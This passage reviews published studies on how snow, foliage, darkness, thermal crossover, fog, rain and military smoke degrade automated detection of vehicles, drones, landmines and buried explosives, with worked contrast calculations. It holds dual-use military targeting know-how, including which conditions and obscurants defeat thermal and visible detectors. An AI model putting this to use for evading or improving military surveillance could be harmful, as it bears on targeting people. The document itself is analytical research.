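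These detectors are now old, and their scores don't measure how much snow reduces accuracy, because all of them were trained on the Swedish snow images and the dataset has no matching test without snow. Mokayed and colleagues list other drone collections on which similar detectors found over 90% of vehicles, but those collections also differ in country, flight height and the size of the cars. It is also unclear how much snow contributed to the poor scores of Maven's models in Ukraine.

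*Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a newer detector that scored 79.4 on the same test of the Swedish videos. The detector and its training therefore account for at least 23 of the points missing from the best 2023 score, since the cars were visible enough for another model to find them.

Li and colleagues themselves worked with YOLO11n, a detector small enough to run on a drone, and with unlabeled snow footage, which costs little more than the flight. They altered the color and sharpness of each frame at random and trained an extra network to produce matching features for the same patch before and after the change. Combining this network with YOLO11n raised its score from 61.3 to 70.2. In a second test, the score rose from 46.6 to 58.2. (The study's introduction gives the second gain as 2.8 points,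 which does not match its table.)

The second test is harder, and snow depth may be one reason. The first test includes a video with at most 1 centimeter of snow, while the second uses only a video with 5 to 10 centimeters of fresh snow. However, the drone filmed the scene with less snow from 150 meters under dense cloud and the other from 250 meters under a clear sky, so the 15-point difference is at best weak evidence that snow depth matters.

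### The same trees with and without leaves

Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, come closer to changing only the season. They filmed small drones flying against a background of trees at two urban sites with many trees, in summer and again in winter, from the same camera positions. The drone detector, designed for objects that blend into vegetation, had been trained on computer-generated images and several thousand real ones from other places.

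| Site and season | AP50 | AP at 25% overlap | Drones missed | False share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, summer | 74.3 | 76.4 | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| Site 1, winter | 82.7 | 93.1 | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Site 2, summer | 90.9 | 98.5 | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| Site 2, winter | 74.9 | 98.3 | 2.5% | 5.4% |

AP50 was 8 points higher in winter at the first site and 16 points lower at the second, but the detector missed fewer drones in winter at both. At the second site, the difference between the seasons almost vanishes when a box needs only 25% overlap, so the low winter score comes mainly from badly placed boxes. The drones there were much smaller in the winter images, and the same placement error reduces overlap more for a small target. If a box is 4 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, its overlap with a target 20 pixels square is 47%, which is below the 50% that AP50 requires. With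 a target 60 pixels square, the overlap is 77%.

The bare trees probably helped at the second site, where the detector found more drones in winter even though they were smaller. The evidence from the first site is weaker, because the tiniest drones made up 29% of the targets there in summer and only 13% in winter. False detections fell at one site and rose at the other, which suggests that their number depends on what the missing leaves uncover.

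Lenhard and colleagues also tested artificial seasons by re-rendering scenes from an existing synthetic dataset with green, autumn and leafless trees, and with rain, fog and snow. Adding over 50,000 of these images to the training set raised AP50 at the first site from 74.3 to 79.4 in summer and cut the share of detections that were false from 8.3% to 0.4%. At the second site, it cut the false share in winter from 5.4% to 0.6%, but AP50 fell by another 7 points, again because of box placement. Seven standard detectors gained 10 to 14 points on a public collection with summer and winter footage but still missed about as many drones.

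Some of these gains could come simply from having more images. To test this, the researchers replaced ordinary synthetic images with seasonal ones and kept the total constant. Scores still rose on average at the two fixed-camera sites, but not consistently on the public collections. Nobody trained the detector on real footage from the two sites, so it remains unknown how much of the lost performance such training could recover.

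### January against May in a minefield

Winter also gave better results in a study of landmine detection, *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká, 2025). The researchers used a drone with a color camera and a long-wave thermal camera to film 21 inert mines on the ground at Leavenworth, Kansas. They blended the two images in 11 proportions, from pure color to pure thermal. They trained 27 detectors on different combinations of month and time of day and tested all of them on images from both months, taken at heights of 5 to 20 meters. The table gives the mean AP50 over all detectors, blends and heights.

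| | Morning | Noon | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47.6 | 46.7 | 50.8 |
| May | 36.1 | 29.3 | 35.4 |

The published site description mentions no snow, so the comparison is between dormant and growing vegetation. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that dormant plants and frozen soil made a steadier thermal background in January, against which the plastic mines stayed warmer. They suspect thermal crossover at noon in May. The January explanation fits the measurements only partly, since the ground was −10.9°C in the morning but 8.5°C by noon. The detectors also averaged 51.1 on pure color images but only 14.5 on pure thermal ones. Thinner vegetation that hid less of each mine could explain January's better results just as well, but the researchers recorded temperature and light at each session, not plant cover.

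Height mattered as much as season. The same study also reports a different average, which gives higher scores throughout. By that measure, images taken from 5 meters up scored 95.4 at noon in January and 95.0 at noon in May. From 20 meters, the May noon score fell to 45.5, while the January noon score stayed above 85 at every height. The mines were evidently visible in May too, and season made a difference only when they covered few pixels. Flying lower may therefore raise May scores more than further training would.

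The test was small, with about 20 photographs for each combination of month and time of day. In a separate comparison of four detector designs in the same study, January afternoons were the hardest condition instead of the easiest. The 50.8 figure is therefore uncertain, and the evidence for January's advantage is stronger for mornings.

YOLOv11, the best of the 27-detector series, scored 96.5 when trained on both months, 92.4 on May alone and 84.6 on January alone. The January set had less than a fifth as many images as the May set, which could explain the lower score. Because the test images mixed both months, these results do not show how much of the gap between January and May is recoverable, but they suggest that a team with images from two seasons should train on both.

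### How much of a vehicle has to be visible

In the drone and mine studies, leaves and grass were mostly background. When they cover the target, accuracy depends on how much of it they hide and in what pattern. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, measured this for CLIP models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. CLIP models learn from captioned images from the internet and can name an object without labeled examples by comparing its picture with written descriptions. The researchers covered 0 to 100% of each photograph with gray masks, in steps of 5%.

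One of the stronger models correctly identified 81% of the uncovered vehicles. Its accuracy fell to roughly 59% when six vertical bars hid about 80% of the image, and to about 21% when thin, rain-like streaks hid the same share, compared with 6% for guessing. The pattern probably matters because this model first cuts an image into squares 14 pixels wide, and bars leave some squares intact while fine streaks damage nearly all of them. Foliage can have either effect, since a tree trunk resembles a bar and a leafy twig is closer to the streaks. Unlike the gray masks, real leaves also have color and texture that a model can confuse with the vehicle. The 80% refers to the whole image, so the hidden share of the vehicle varied.

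A comparison of two older CLIP models shows that much of this loss comes from the model. Both correctly identified 34.8% of the uncovered vehicles. When small dots covered the same amount of each image for both models, one kept 60% of that accuracy and the other 38%, averaged over all amounts of cover. The better model is a transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another from its first layers. The other is a convolutional network, which begins by combining neighboring pixels, so a covered spot affects everything around it.

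Training on clear photographs does not reliably add this tolerance. Van Woerden and colleagues trained only the last layer of a third model, using 16 photographs of each vehicle. Accuracy on uncovered vehicles rose from 56% to 84%. But with dots covering 30% of the image, the trained version scored 43% and the original 49%, and both averaged about 30% across all amounts of cover. Retraining the whole model gave 93% on uncovered vehicles and an average of about 42%. Comparing scores only on clear images would therefore underestimate the difference between the two kinds of training.

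The best evidence on real branches comes from the camouflage study by Stein and colleagues, where foliage reduced detection more than the other two types of cover tested. Their detector scored 54.1 mAP on 93 photographs of vehicles under foliage, 32.5 points less than on uncovered vehicles. Adding black bars to the training images raised this score only to 58.6, but adding generated foliage raised it to 74.2, so at least 20 of the lost points were recoverable. The other 12 may have been lost partly because the branches hid details of the vehicles and partly because the generated foliage was an imperfect substitute for real foliage.

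These photographs are close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles in them are generally easy to find. Telling one tank or howitzer from another is difficult when branches cover the details that differ. Performance would probably drop much more for a 20-pixel-long truck under trees, and training would recover less of the loss.

Detection also depends on how much an object contrasts with its surroundings, not only on how much of it is visible. In examples from *SeamCam* (2026), a method for scoring camouflage, a detector was confident about partly hidden animals that contrasted with their surroundings but had little confidence in fully visible animals that blended in. Similarly, a green truck in front of a hedge could be harder to detect than a white one half behind it. Another sensor may restore the contrast. According to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle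 Detection* (2026), paints and nets that match their surroundings in visible light can still reflect other wavelengths differently, and a thermal camera can pick up a warm engine or exhaust. Neither type of sensing helps where leaves completely block the line of sight, because leaves also block thermal radiation.

A rough calculation shows how severe that limit is under a forest. If leaves are scattered at random and L is the leaf area above each square meter of ground, the fraction of the ground visible from directly above is about e^(−L/2). With L = 4, typical of a dense broadleaf wood, 14% of a vehicle is visible. At a viewing angle of 45°, the line of sight passes through more leaves and only 6% is visible. In winter, branches and trunks with an L of perhaps 1 would leave 61% visible from above. Training cannot enable a model to recover what the leaves hide in a single image, but a moving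 drone can photograph the vehicle through different gaps from each position. If the gaps in successive images were independent, ten summer images would together show 77% of the vehicle. Real gaps overlap from one image to the next, so reaching 77% would take more than ten images, and the vehicle would have to stay still.

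## Night, shadow and the daily heating cycle in infrared

Light and temperature can change a scene within hours, much faster than snow or leaves do. A visible-light camera loses most of its signal after sunset. A thermal camera keeps working, but a truck that was brighter than the ground at noon may be darker at midnight, and at some hour in between the two may look equally bright.

### What darkness and shadow do to a visible-light image

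The number of photons a pixel collects varies at random, typically by about √N around an average of N. Suppose pixels on sunlit ground collect 10,000 photons each and pixels on a darker truck collect 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is 20 times the random variation of 100. With a thousandth of the light, the counts fall to 10 and 8, and the difference is smaller than the variation of about 3. A truck that covers 80 pixels would still stand out, because those pixels would collect 640 photons in total instead of the 800 expected from bare ground, and the variation in that total is only about 28. A gun barrel one or two pixels wide would be hard to make out. Darkness should therefore make vehicles hard to identify before it makes them hard to detect.

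Real nights are much darker than that, since a full moon gives roughly 400,000 times less light than the midday sun. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image. A drone flying at 15 meters per second moves 1.5 centimeters during a 1/1000-second exposure and 50 centimeters during a 1/30-second one. The camera can amplify the signal instead, but this also amplifies the noise.

Lamps cause the opposite problem, because they overload some pixels and hide whatever is next to them. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), a study of detection from drones, reports that headlights often cause models trained on daytime scenes to misplace boxes or miss vehicles. Training on night images of civilian traffic can correct this, but the detector might come to rely on headlights, and military vehicles often drive without them.

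Shadows change within hours as well as with latitude and season. A truck 3 meters high casts a 1.7-meter shadow when the sun is 60° above the horizon and a 17-meter shadow when it is at 10°. A dark truck can merge with its own shadow into one long shape, and a building's shadow can cover a truck that was in full sun an hour earlier.

### Measured losses from day to night

In *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection*, Iaboni and Abichandani (2026) flew a drone over a university campus with a color camera, a long-wave thermal camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. They trained the same vehicle detector on day images, on night images and on both.

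| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | not reported | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| Night only | not reported | 84.5 | 77.5 |
| Day and night | 84.0 | 80.0 | 82.2 |

Training on night images recovers 14 points of average precision. The day-only model's score on the combined test set implies that it scored about 85 by day, although average precision does not combine exactly. Its drop from day to night was therefore about 15 points, nearly all of it recoverable. The drop occurred despite the use of a thermal camera. The detector may have relied too much on color by day, or the vehicles may have looked different in the thermal images at night. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

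The thermal images still helped detection. In the main experiments, the detector scored 84.2 on the combined test set with all three cameras, 74.9 without the color camera, and 66.3 without the thermal camera.

In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) found a similar recoverable loss for images taken from cars. Xu trained a small detector on 40,000 images from an American driving collection and varied how many of them showed night scenes. The detector's AP50 at night was 31.8 with no night images, 41.9 with 5,000 and 45.5 with 20,000. The first 5,000 night images accounted for about three quarters of the 13.7-point gain. The recoverable loss may be larger, because Xu did not train a detector on night images alone.

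In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the same American collection and tested them on *ACDC*, a Swiss collection. At night the detectors' scores fell by up to 62.9%. The country and the camera changed along with the light, so darkness cannot account for all of this. The test also gives equal weight to cars, people, buses and trucks, so half of the score depends on only 57 buses and 22 trucks in the 487 night images.

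Rain makes detection at night even harder. *RT-SDGOD* (2026), which tests detectors trained on clear days, describes a clear night as a milder change than a rainy night or rainy dusk. Its method improved on a strong standard detector by 1.6 points on clear nights and 5.5 points on rainy nights.

### How a vehicle and the ground trade places in thermal images

A parked truck's thin steel panels heat and cool quickly, while the ground stores heat and changes temperature slowly. Overnight the panels radiate heat to the cold sky and become colder than the soil. After sunrise they warm faster than the ground, becoming hotter than it and staying hotter for most of the day. Toward evening they cool faster and drop below the ground's temperature again. A typical sunny day therefore has two thermal crossovers, one in the morning and one around dusk.

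Michelson contrast measures the difference in brightness between target and background relative to their sum:

C = (target − background) ÷ (target + background).

The table below applies it to a hypothetical truck with its engine off. The camera, also hypothetical, gives each surface a gray level of five times its temperature in degrees Celsius.

| Time | Truck | Ground | Gray levels | Contrast |
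|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | 6°C | 10°C | 30 and 50 | −0.25 |
| 08:00 | 14°C | 14°C | 70 and 70 | 0 |
| 13:00 | 42°C | 34°C | 210 and 170 | +0.11 |
| 18:30 | 24°C | 24°C | 120 and 120 | 0 |
| 22:00 | 12°C | 17°C | 60 and 85 | −0.17 |

A detector trained only on the 13:00 images would learn that trucks are brighter than the ground, so it would lose accuracy at 05:00, when they are darker. A person can still see the truck in both images, so training on images from both times should recover much of that accuracy. At 08:00 and 18:30, the truck and the ground have the same gray level, so no training would help much in detecting the truck from a single thermal image.

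The size of the contrast depends on the camera's scale as well as on the scene. In the table, the 4-degree difference before dawn gives a stronger contrast than the 8-degree difference at 13:00. If we calculate contrast from emitted energy instead of gray levels, the 13:00 contrast is stronger, at about +0.05 compared with about −0.03 before dawn. Automatic contrast adjustment in real cameras changes the gray levels further. As Lenhard and colleagues point out, public datasets seldom record the adjustment settings, and without them the gray levels can't be converted back to temperatures.

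Crossover also lasts longer than the moment when the temperatures are equal. If the ground temperature varies by 1.5 degrees from spot to spot, the truck in the example differs from the ground by less than that for about two hours around 08:00. However, a truck's tires, glass and steel warm at different rates, so parts of it may remain visible after its average contrast has vanished. Such parts can't be distinguished on a target only a few pixels wide, which may be one reason the detector of Lenhard and colleagues missed so many more drones during crossover.

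On a vehicle with a running engine, the hood, exhaust and tires can stay bright against cold ground all night, and they remain warm for some time after the engine stops. This heat helps detection, but a model trained on recently driven vehicles could learn to rely on hot spots that a truck parked since the previous day lacks.

Background contrast can also reverse. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) shows the same stretch of coast at Duck, North Carolina, at two times of day, with land brighter than water at one time and darker at the other. Water changes temperature more slowly than land, so a model that has learned to recognize a shoreline as bright land next to dark water can encounter the opposite pattern.

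People keep a fairly steady temperature, so their contrast in infrared depends mainly on the temperature of the ground. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) tested software for spotting poachers from drones, with volunteers posing as poachers. In three morning flights, the software found 77%, 81% and 100% of the volunteers. Evening results varied widely, and surfaces that had absorbed heat during the day produced false detections for hours after the sun was strongest. The advantage of mornings is plausible but not firmly established, because there were few flights, the volunteers hid in different places, and the researchers kept no detailed record of the weather.

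Clouds matter even when nothing changes temperature, because surfaces reflect some infrared radiation from the sky. Clausen, Dorvee and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial and Temporal Variance in the Thermal Response of Buried Objects*, give the relation

T_s⁴ = εT_t⁴ + (1 − ε)T_b⁴,

where T_s is the temperature the camera registers, T_t the true temperature of the surface and T_b that of the surroundings it reflects, all in kelvins. The emissivity ε is the share of radiation that a surface emits compared with a perfect emitter. Suppose that a truck and the ground are both at 15°C, with emissivities of 0.85 and 0.95. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −40°C, the truck appears 4.3 degrees colder than the ground. Under low cloud at 10°C, the gap shrinks to 0.5 degrees. A cloudy sky can therefore remove most of the contrast at an hour when a clear sky would provide plenty.

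### Infrared variation since 2017

Kim, Song and Kim (2017) study military target recognition in *Infrared Variation Optimized Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. Their example images show how a vehicle's thermal appearance changes with the month (March and November), the time of day (09:00, 15:00 and 21:00) and the weather (clear, cloudy and rainy). Real images with this variety were not available, so they used a simulator to render 16 vehicles, ten of them military, from 72 directions and four camera angles.

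Training a network on more kinds of image was not enough by itself. The training error stayed at about 15% when noisy and long-wave images were added to the ordinary mid-wave ones. Training succeeded after each image was first processed by stretching its contrast, so that the darkest pixel became 0 and the brightest 255, and smoothing it slightly to reduce noise. Along one line through a T-72 tank, this processing cut the typical difference in brightness between normal, noisy, cloudy and blurred versions from 51.7 gray levels to 12.1.

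This method helps when contrast is weak, but it cannot correct a reversal. For the truck in the table, it would turn gray levels 210 and 170 into 255 and 0, and levels 30 and 50 into 0 and 255. At crossover it would mostly stretch the noise. Kim and colleagues also tested their network on blurred and noisy copies of the training images, so their results do not measure how well the network would work at a new hour or in a new season.

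*YOLOatr* later tested a detector on real thermal video from the US Army's DSIAC collection, using mid-wave footage of vehicles in a desert by day and night. The detector scored 99.6 at the distances in its training set, 1 to 2.5 kilometers, but 37.7 at 3 kilometers. At 3 kilometers, it scored 62.2 on the T-72 tank and 16.3 on a pickup truck, a gap the study attributes to the tank's greater size and heat. The training and test sets both mixed day and night images, so the high score shows that one model can handle both conditions when it has seen both. The study did not test how a model trained only on daytime images would perform at night.

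Later work also suggests that the choice of training images matters more than the choice of network. Lenhard and colleagues compared seven detectors trained on the same images, and their scores on one thermal drone collection ranged from 64.8 to 75.9 at 25% overlap. When they trained one detector on five different sets of images, its scores on that collection ranged from 13.1 to 74.7. Those sets differed in many ways besides hour and season. Eker and colleagues have tried to fill gaps in thermal training data with generated images.

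### Buried objects in New Hampshire

The US Army's Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory has studied the daily heating cycle in unusual detail because soldiers need to find buried explosives. An infrared camera can detect a buried object only indirectly, through a slight difference in surface temperature where the object, or the digging, has changed how the soil heats and cools.

In 2016, Clausen and colleagues cleared a plot about 3 meters square in Hanover, New Hampshire, and buried two metal and two plastic objects under 5 centimeters of soil. They also dug up and refilled one spot without burying anything. That spot matters because digging alone changes the soil's density and brings fine particles to the surface, and the effect can last for weeks. A detector trained only on fresh burials could learn to find disturbed soil and then miss an object buried months earlier.

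A thermal camera on a tower imaged the plot while instruments recorded soil moisture, sunlight, wind and temperatures at several depths every 15 minutes. The surface temperature varied from place to place even without buried objects, which Clausen and colleagues attribute to sunlight, heat exchange with the air, and differences in the soil's temperature, density, moisture and roughness. The camera's readings sometimes differed by 10 degrees or more from those of sensors in the soil, mostly when the ground was warm. Part of this gap arose because the recording equipment could not register more than 35°C.

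For a second test bed at the same laboratory, the team mixed the soil to make it more uniform and buried four fertilizer-filled boxes, two 5 centimeters deep and two 25 centimeters deep. *Environmentally Informed Buried Object Recognition* (Bragdon, Truong and Clausen, 2022) describes two periods when buried objects are easier to detect, one near dawn and one after sundown. Between those periods, sunlight heats the soil and the objects until the contrast between them fades. Rain also hides the objects, because water soaking into the ground evens out the temperatures.

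*Buried-object-detection improvements incorporating environmental phenomenology into signature physics* (Clausen, Truong and colleagues, 2022) identified the five measurements that most affected visibility: soil moisture, incoming sunlight, air temperature, humidity and air pressure. Bragdon and colleagues later supplied these measurements to a two-step detection method.

1. Conventional image processing smooths the thermal image, finds edges and marks suspicious patches. The team set it to accept many false alarms so as to miss fewer objects. In one image from a September evening, it marked all four boxes and two empty patches.
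2. A neural network decides whether each patch contains an object. One part turns the patch into 100 numbers, another turns the five weather and soil readings into 8, and a final part bases its decision on all 108.

The second step can remove false alarms but cannot recover an object that the first step missed. The first step may also miss objects when contrast reverses. Its published rule keeps only patches that are darker than the image's average by a set margin, so it would presumably discard a patch where the buried object made the surface brighter.

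The team processed 51,240 images from May to November 2018, which yielded 271,673 patches. They trained on 131 randomly chosen days and tested on the other 55, so that nearly identical images taken five minutes apart could not end up in both sets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random patch with an object above a random patch without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

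| Input to the network | AUC, training days | AUC, test days | Accuracy, test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch only | 0.90 | 0.51 | 45% |
| Image patch and five readings | 0.93 | 0.92 | 83% |

The network that received only images had learned almost nothing that carried over to new days. The readings could help because a dark patch may indicate a buried box at one hour and damp soil at another, and the image alone does not show which. Errors were still more common when the soil was wet or the air was close to freezing.

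But the gain may partly reflect how the team built the dataset. To balance it, they included images from the two months before they buried the boxes on 11 July. If patches from those months counted as empty, the network could have used air temperature and humidity to guess the time of year, and therefore whether the boxes had been buried. Splitting the days at random would not prevent this, because test days fell between training days with similar weather. All patches in one image also share the same readings, so the readings alone cannot distinguish a box from a false alarm in that image. Comparing the two networks only on images taken after 11 July would show how much of the gain remains when the network cannot use the time of year to tell whether the boxes were buried.

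The test also covered one bed of bare soil with the same four boxes. For a harder test, the laboratory collected thermal images of buried and surface objects in New Hampshire, Mississippi, Arizona and Panama. It also changed the part of the network that handles the readings to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses whatever measurements a site provides into a short list of numbers, so the method can work when some instruments are missing.

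The researchers then tested the method in a climate absent from the training images. For a wet tropical site, for example, the training images could come from a similar subtropical climate or from a very different one. They also tried adding synthetic images based on the physics of heat flow. This design is much better for measuring the value of weather readings in a new deployment, because a network can no longer succeed by recognizing the time of year at a single site. But weather readings from Panama may lie far outside the range of those from New Hampshire, and a network that depends on them could then do worse than one that uses images alone.

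## Smoke, dust, fog, rain and turbulent air

The air between a camera and a vehicle can hide the vehicle even when it differs clearly from the ground behind it. Smoke, dust, fog and rain block light from the vehicle and scatter other light into the lens. Turbulent air bends the light, so shapes blur and wobble. How well training can compensate for these effects depends mainly on how much contrast still reaches the camera.

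### How contrast fades with distance

In uniform fog, every meter removes the same fraction of the light that enters it. Transmission t, the fraction that gets across, therefore falls exponentially with distance d:

t = e^(−βd).

The extinction coefficient β measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. Fog also scatters daylight toward the camera, which lays a pale veil over the image. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, combine the two effects:

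I = J × t + A × (1 − t).

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness of the object in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog.

Visibility V is the greatest distance at which a person can see a black object against the horizon. If the person needs 2% contrast to see it, then e^(−βV) = 0.02, so the extinction coefficient β is 3.912 ÷ V. With a visibility of 2 kilometers, β is 1.956 per kilometer, and about 14% of the contrast remains at 1 kilometer and 2% at 2 kilometers.

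Suppose a truck has a gray level of 60, the ground 100 and the fog 200. At 1 kilometer, the camera records about 180 for the truck and 186 for the ground. A detector can learn to use that 6-level difference if camera noise is low enough. At 2 kilometers, the difference is 0.8, less than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the detector has almost nothing to learn from.

Visibility figures depend on the contrast threshold used to define them. Many instruments use 5%, which makes β equal to 3.00 ÷ V, so a visibility of 2 kilometers means that 22% of the contrast survives at 1 kilometer. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that the formula works only when an object of ordinary size is visible from tens of kilometers away. Transmission measured with a laser is safer to compare, at least if the laser and the camera look through the same air, because smoke is patchy. If a flat layer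 of smoke transmits 10% of the light to a drone looking straight down, it transmits only 4% to a drone looking down at 45°.

### Which wavelengths get through

A particle scatters very little light if it is much smaller than the light's wavelength, but scatters strongly once it is about as large. The sizes below are approximate.

| Obscurant | Particle diameter | Compared with green light (0.55 micrometers) | Compared with long-wave infrared (10 micrometers) |
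|---|---|---|---|
| Haze, wood smoke, oil smoke | 0.2–1 micrometer | similar | 10 to 50 times smaller |
| Fog | 2–40 micrometers | larger | from 5 times smaller to 4 times larger |
| Dust behind a vehicle | 1–100 micrometers | larger | from 10 times smaller to 10 times larger |
| Rain | 0.5–5 millimeters | far larger | far larger |

Thermal cameras see through much smoke and haze. *FlameFinder* (2024), a study of wildfires filmed from a drone, shows visible-light and thermal images of the same flame at two moments 7 seconds apart. Drifting smoke made the two visible-light images look very different, while the thermal images hardly changed.

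Fog's effect on a thermal camera depends on droplet size. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) explains that fog droplets scatter thermal infrared less than visible light, so a thermal camera can see much farther. That advantage shrinks as the droplets grow to the size of the infrared wavelength, so two fogs with the same visibility to the eye can affect a thermal camera differently. A French fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand can produce both small and large droplets, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). A thin film of water on the lens also blocks thermal infrared. During the 36-hour closure of Gatwick airport over drone sightings, dense fog and light precipitation made both visible and thermal cameras less effective, according to reports cited in *Evaluating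 the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026).

Armies make smoke that exploits these rules. The US Army's M56E1 generator spreads fog oil to block visible-light cameras, graphite to block infrared ones and carbon fiber to block radar (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, 2022). The M58, an armored smoke vehicle, can make visible-light smoke for 90 minutes without resupply but infrared smoke for only 30. Soldiers may also carry infrared smoke by hand. Defense One's *ARL finds new ways to measure the fog of war* (2014) describes an Army grenade designed to defeat both thermal imagers and night-vision devices. A thermal detector that works in smoke from burning scrub could therefore fail against a smoke screen made to block infrared, and testing it in ordinary smoke would not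 reveal the problem.

### Detection at measured visibility

The best measurements come from test halls, where instruments record the fog's density while cameras film. Segonne and Duthon filmed 100 people walking through a street scene in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber and ran YOLOv3, a standard detector, on the images. The farthest path was about 18 meters from the camera. The scores are average precision, and the contrast column is calculated from the 5% definition of visibility.

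| Visibility | Contrast left at 18 meters | Score at 50% overlap | Score at 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | nearly all | 90 | 65 |
| 23 meters | 10% | 85 | 56 |
| 10 meters | 0.5% | 27 | 8 |

The detector's performance fell little when a tenth of the contrast remained at the far end of the chamber, but it collapsed almost entirely in the thicker fog. At 10 meters of visibility, people disappeared completely from the visible-light images halfway down the chamber, so training on such images would not help a detector find them. The team needed thermal images to label them.

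Small changes in fog density also mattered. Visibility varied slightly during the 23-meter tests, and Segonne and Duthon found a score (at 70% overlap) of 50 when it was 19 to 21 meters and 64 when it was 24 to 26. The higher score almost equals the clear-weather one, though the groups may also have differed in who was walking and where. A test labeled only "fog" could have been run at a visibility above or below such a drop in score.

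The equations predict the same contrast for a target 18 meters away in 23-meter visibility as for one 1.6 kilometers away in 2-kilometer visibility. But the distant target covers far fewer pixels, so the chamber result is a best case for military ranges.

Thermal cameras kept working in much thicker fog. Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, tested four long-wave cameras in the same chamber, with a pedestrian and a parked electric car 10 to 25 meters away. People watching the videos could make out the pedestrian at 25 meters once visibility reached about 15 or 16 meters, when less than 1% of visible light would cross that distance. An unmodified detector, YOLOv5s, found the pedestrian in at least 90% of images at these visibilities:

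| Camera's angle of view | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 18° | 13 meters and above | 31 meters and above |
| 30° | 14 meters and above | 21 meters and above |
| 60° | 16 meters and above | 31 meters and above |
| 90° | never | never |

The parked car was harder to find because it was nearly the same temperature as its surroundings. The 90° camera failed even in the thinnest fog tested, probably because its wide view left too few pixels on each target. Detections were counted regardless of the class or confidence the detector gave them, so these limits are generous.

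Fog gives off heat, so in a thermal image the term A represents the fog's temperature. When visibility fell to 10 meters, plates heated to 30 to 60°C all appeared at roughly the same gray level. In thinner fog, the 30°C plate gained contrast because its temperature was close to that of the hall but different from that of the fog.

Contrast fell more abruptly than the exponential law predicts. Typical contrast dropped by less than 10% at visibilities above 20 meters, but by more than half between 10 and 15 meters. If the loss is 10% at a visibility of 20 meters, the law predicts a loss of about 16% at 12 meters. Larger droplets in the thickest fog may explain some of the difference. The camera's conversion of its 14-bit measurements into 8-bit images, which Rivera Velázquez and colleagues name as a source of lost detail, may also contribute. If it does, a detector working on the original measurements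 could recover part of the loss.

Short-wave infrared (about 1 to 2.5 micrometers) is less promising, since its wavelengths are still shorter than most fog droplets are wide. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, filmed one person and one car with a visible camera and two short-wave cameras as fog thickened and cleared. The detector YOLOv8 made 103 correct detections out of 174 with the visible camera, and 110 and 101 with the two short-wave cameras. Frame-by-frame plots show that the short-wave cameras did work longer in the thickest fog, and they were at a disadvantage because the detector had been trained only on visible images. At best, short-wave infrared has an advantage over a narrow range of fog densities.

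### Why rain differs from fog

Heavy rain blocks much less light than dense fog. If 100 millimeters of rain fall in an hour, as drops 2 millimeters wide that descend at 6.5 meters per second, the drops fill about four millionths of the air. The attenuation coefficient β is then about 0.006 per meter, and about 73% of the light crosses 50 meters, compared with 5% in fog with 50 meters of visibility. Rain degrades images mostly through bright streaks, drops on the lens and reflections from wet ground.

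In the rain sequence of Mehra and colleagues, YOLOv8 detected the person and the car in all 125 visible-light images but missed 58 of 250 objects in images from one of the short-wave cameras. The scene was close and never changed, so the perfect score is weak evidence that YOLOv8 would detect a distant truck in rain.

In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLO11 and DETR, on images of a pedestrian dummy taken at different distances and rain intensities in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. Rain began to affect the results beyond 30 meters. At 40 meters in the heaviest rain, 100 millimeters per hour, YOLO11 had no detections above the 0.5 confidence threshold, while DETR detected the dummy with a confidence of 0.87. When visibility was 10 meters, both detected the dummy at that distance, YOLO11 with a confidence of 0.83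 and DETR with 0.98.

Fadl and colleagues suggest that DETR did better in rain because it relates all parts of an image to one another. However, DETR was also more confident in dry air, scoring 0.97 to 0.72 at 50 meters, so using the same threshold for each model already favored it. Confidence scores also don't show how many false detections each model would produce at a threshold suited to that model.

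There is far less evidence about dust. The hall at Ingolstadt provides none, and DAWN, a public collection of road images that includes sandstorms, has no measurements of how thick the dust was.

### An Army smoke trial

In the most useful published military trial, Narayanan and colleagues used M56E1 generators to spread fog oil over cars, mannequins, barriers and other objects on a US Army test range. A drone flew over the site at 15 to 50 meters, while a robot filmed from 0.6 meters above the ground. Transmission through the smoke, measured with lasers, fell from 100% to below 1%.

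| Detector | Drone images, AP50 | Change after dehazing, worst to best method | Robot images, AP50 | Change after dehazing, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 69.3 | +0.3 to +8.5 | 69.3 | −1.4 to +3.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | −0.9 to +17.8 | 58.0 | 0 to +10.7 |
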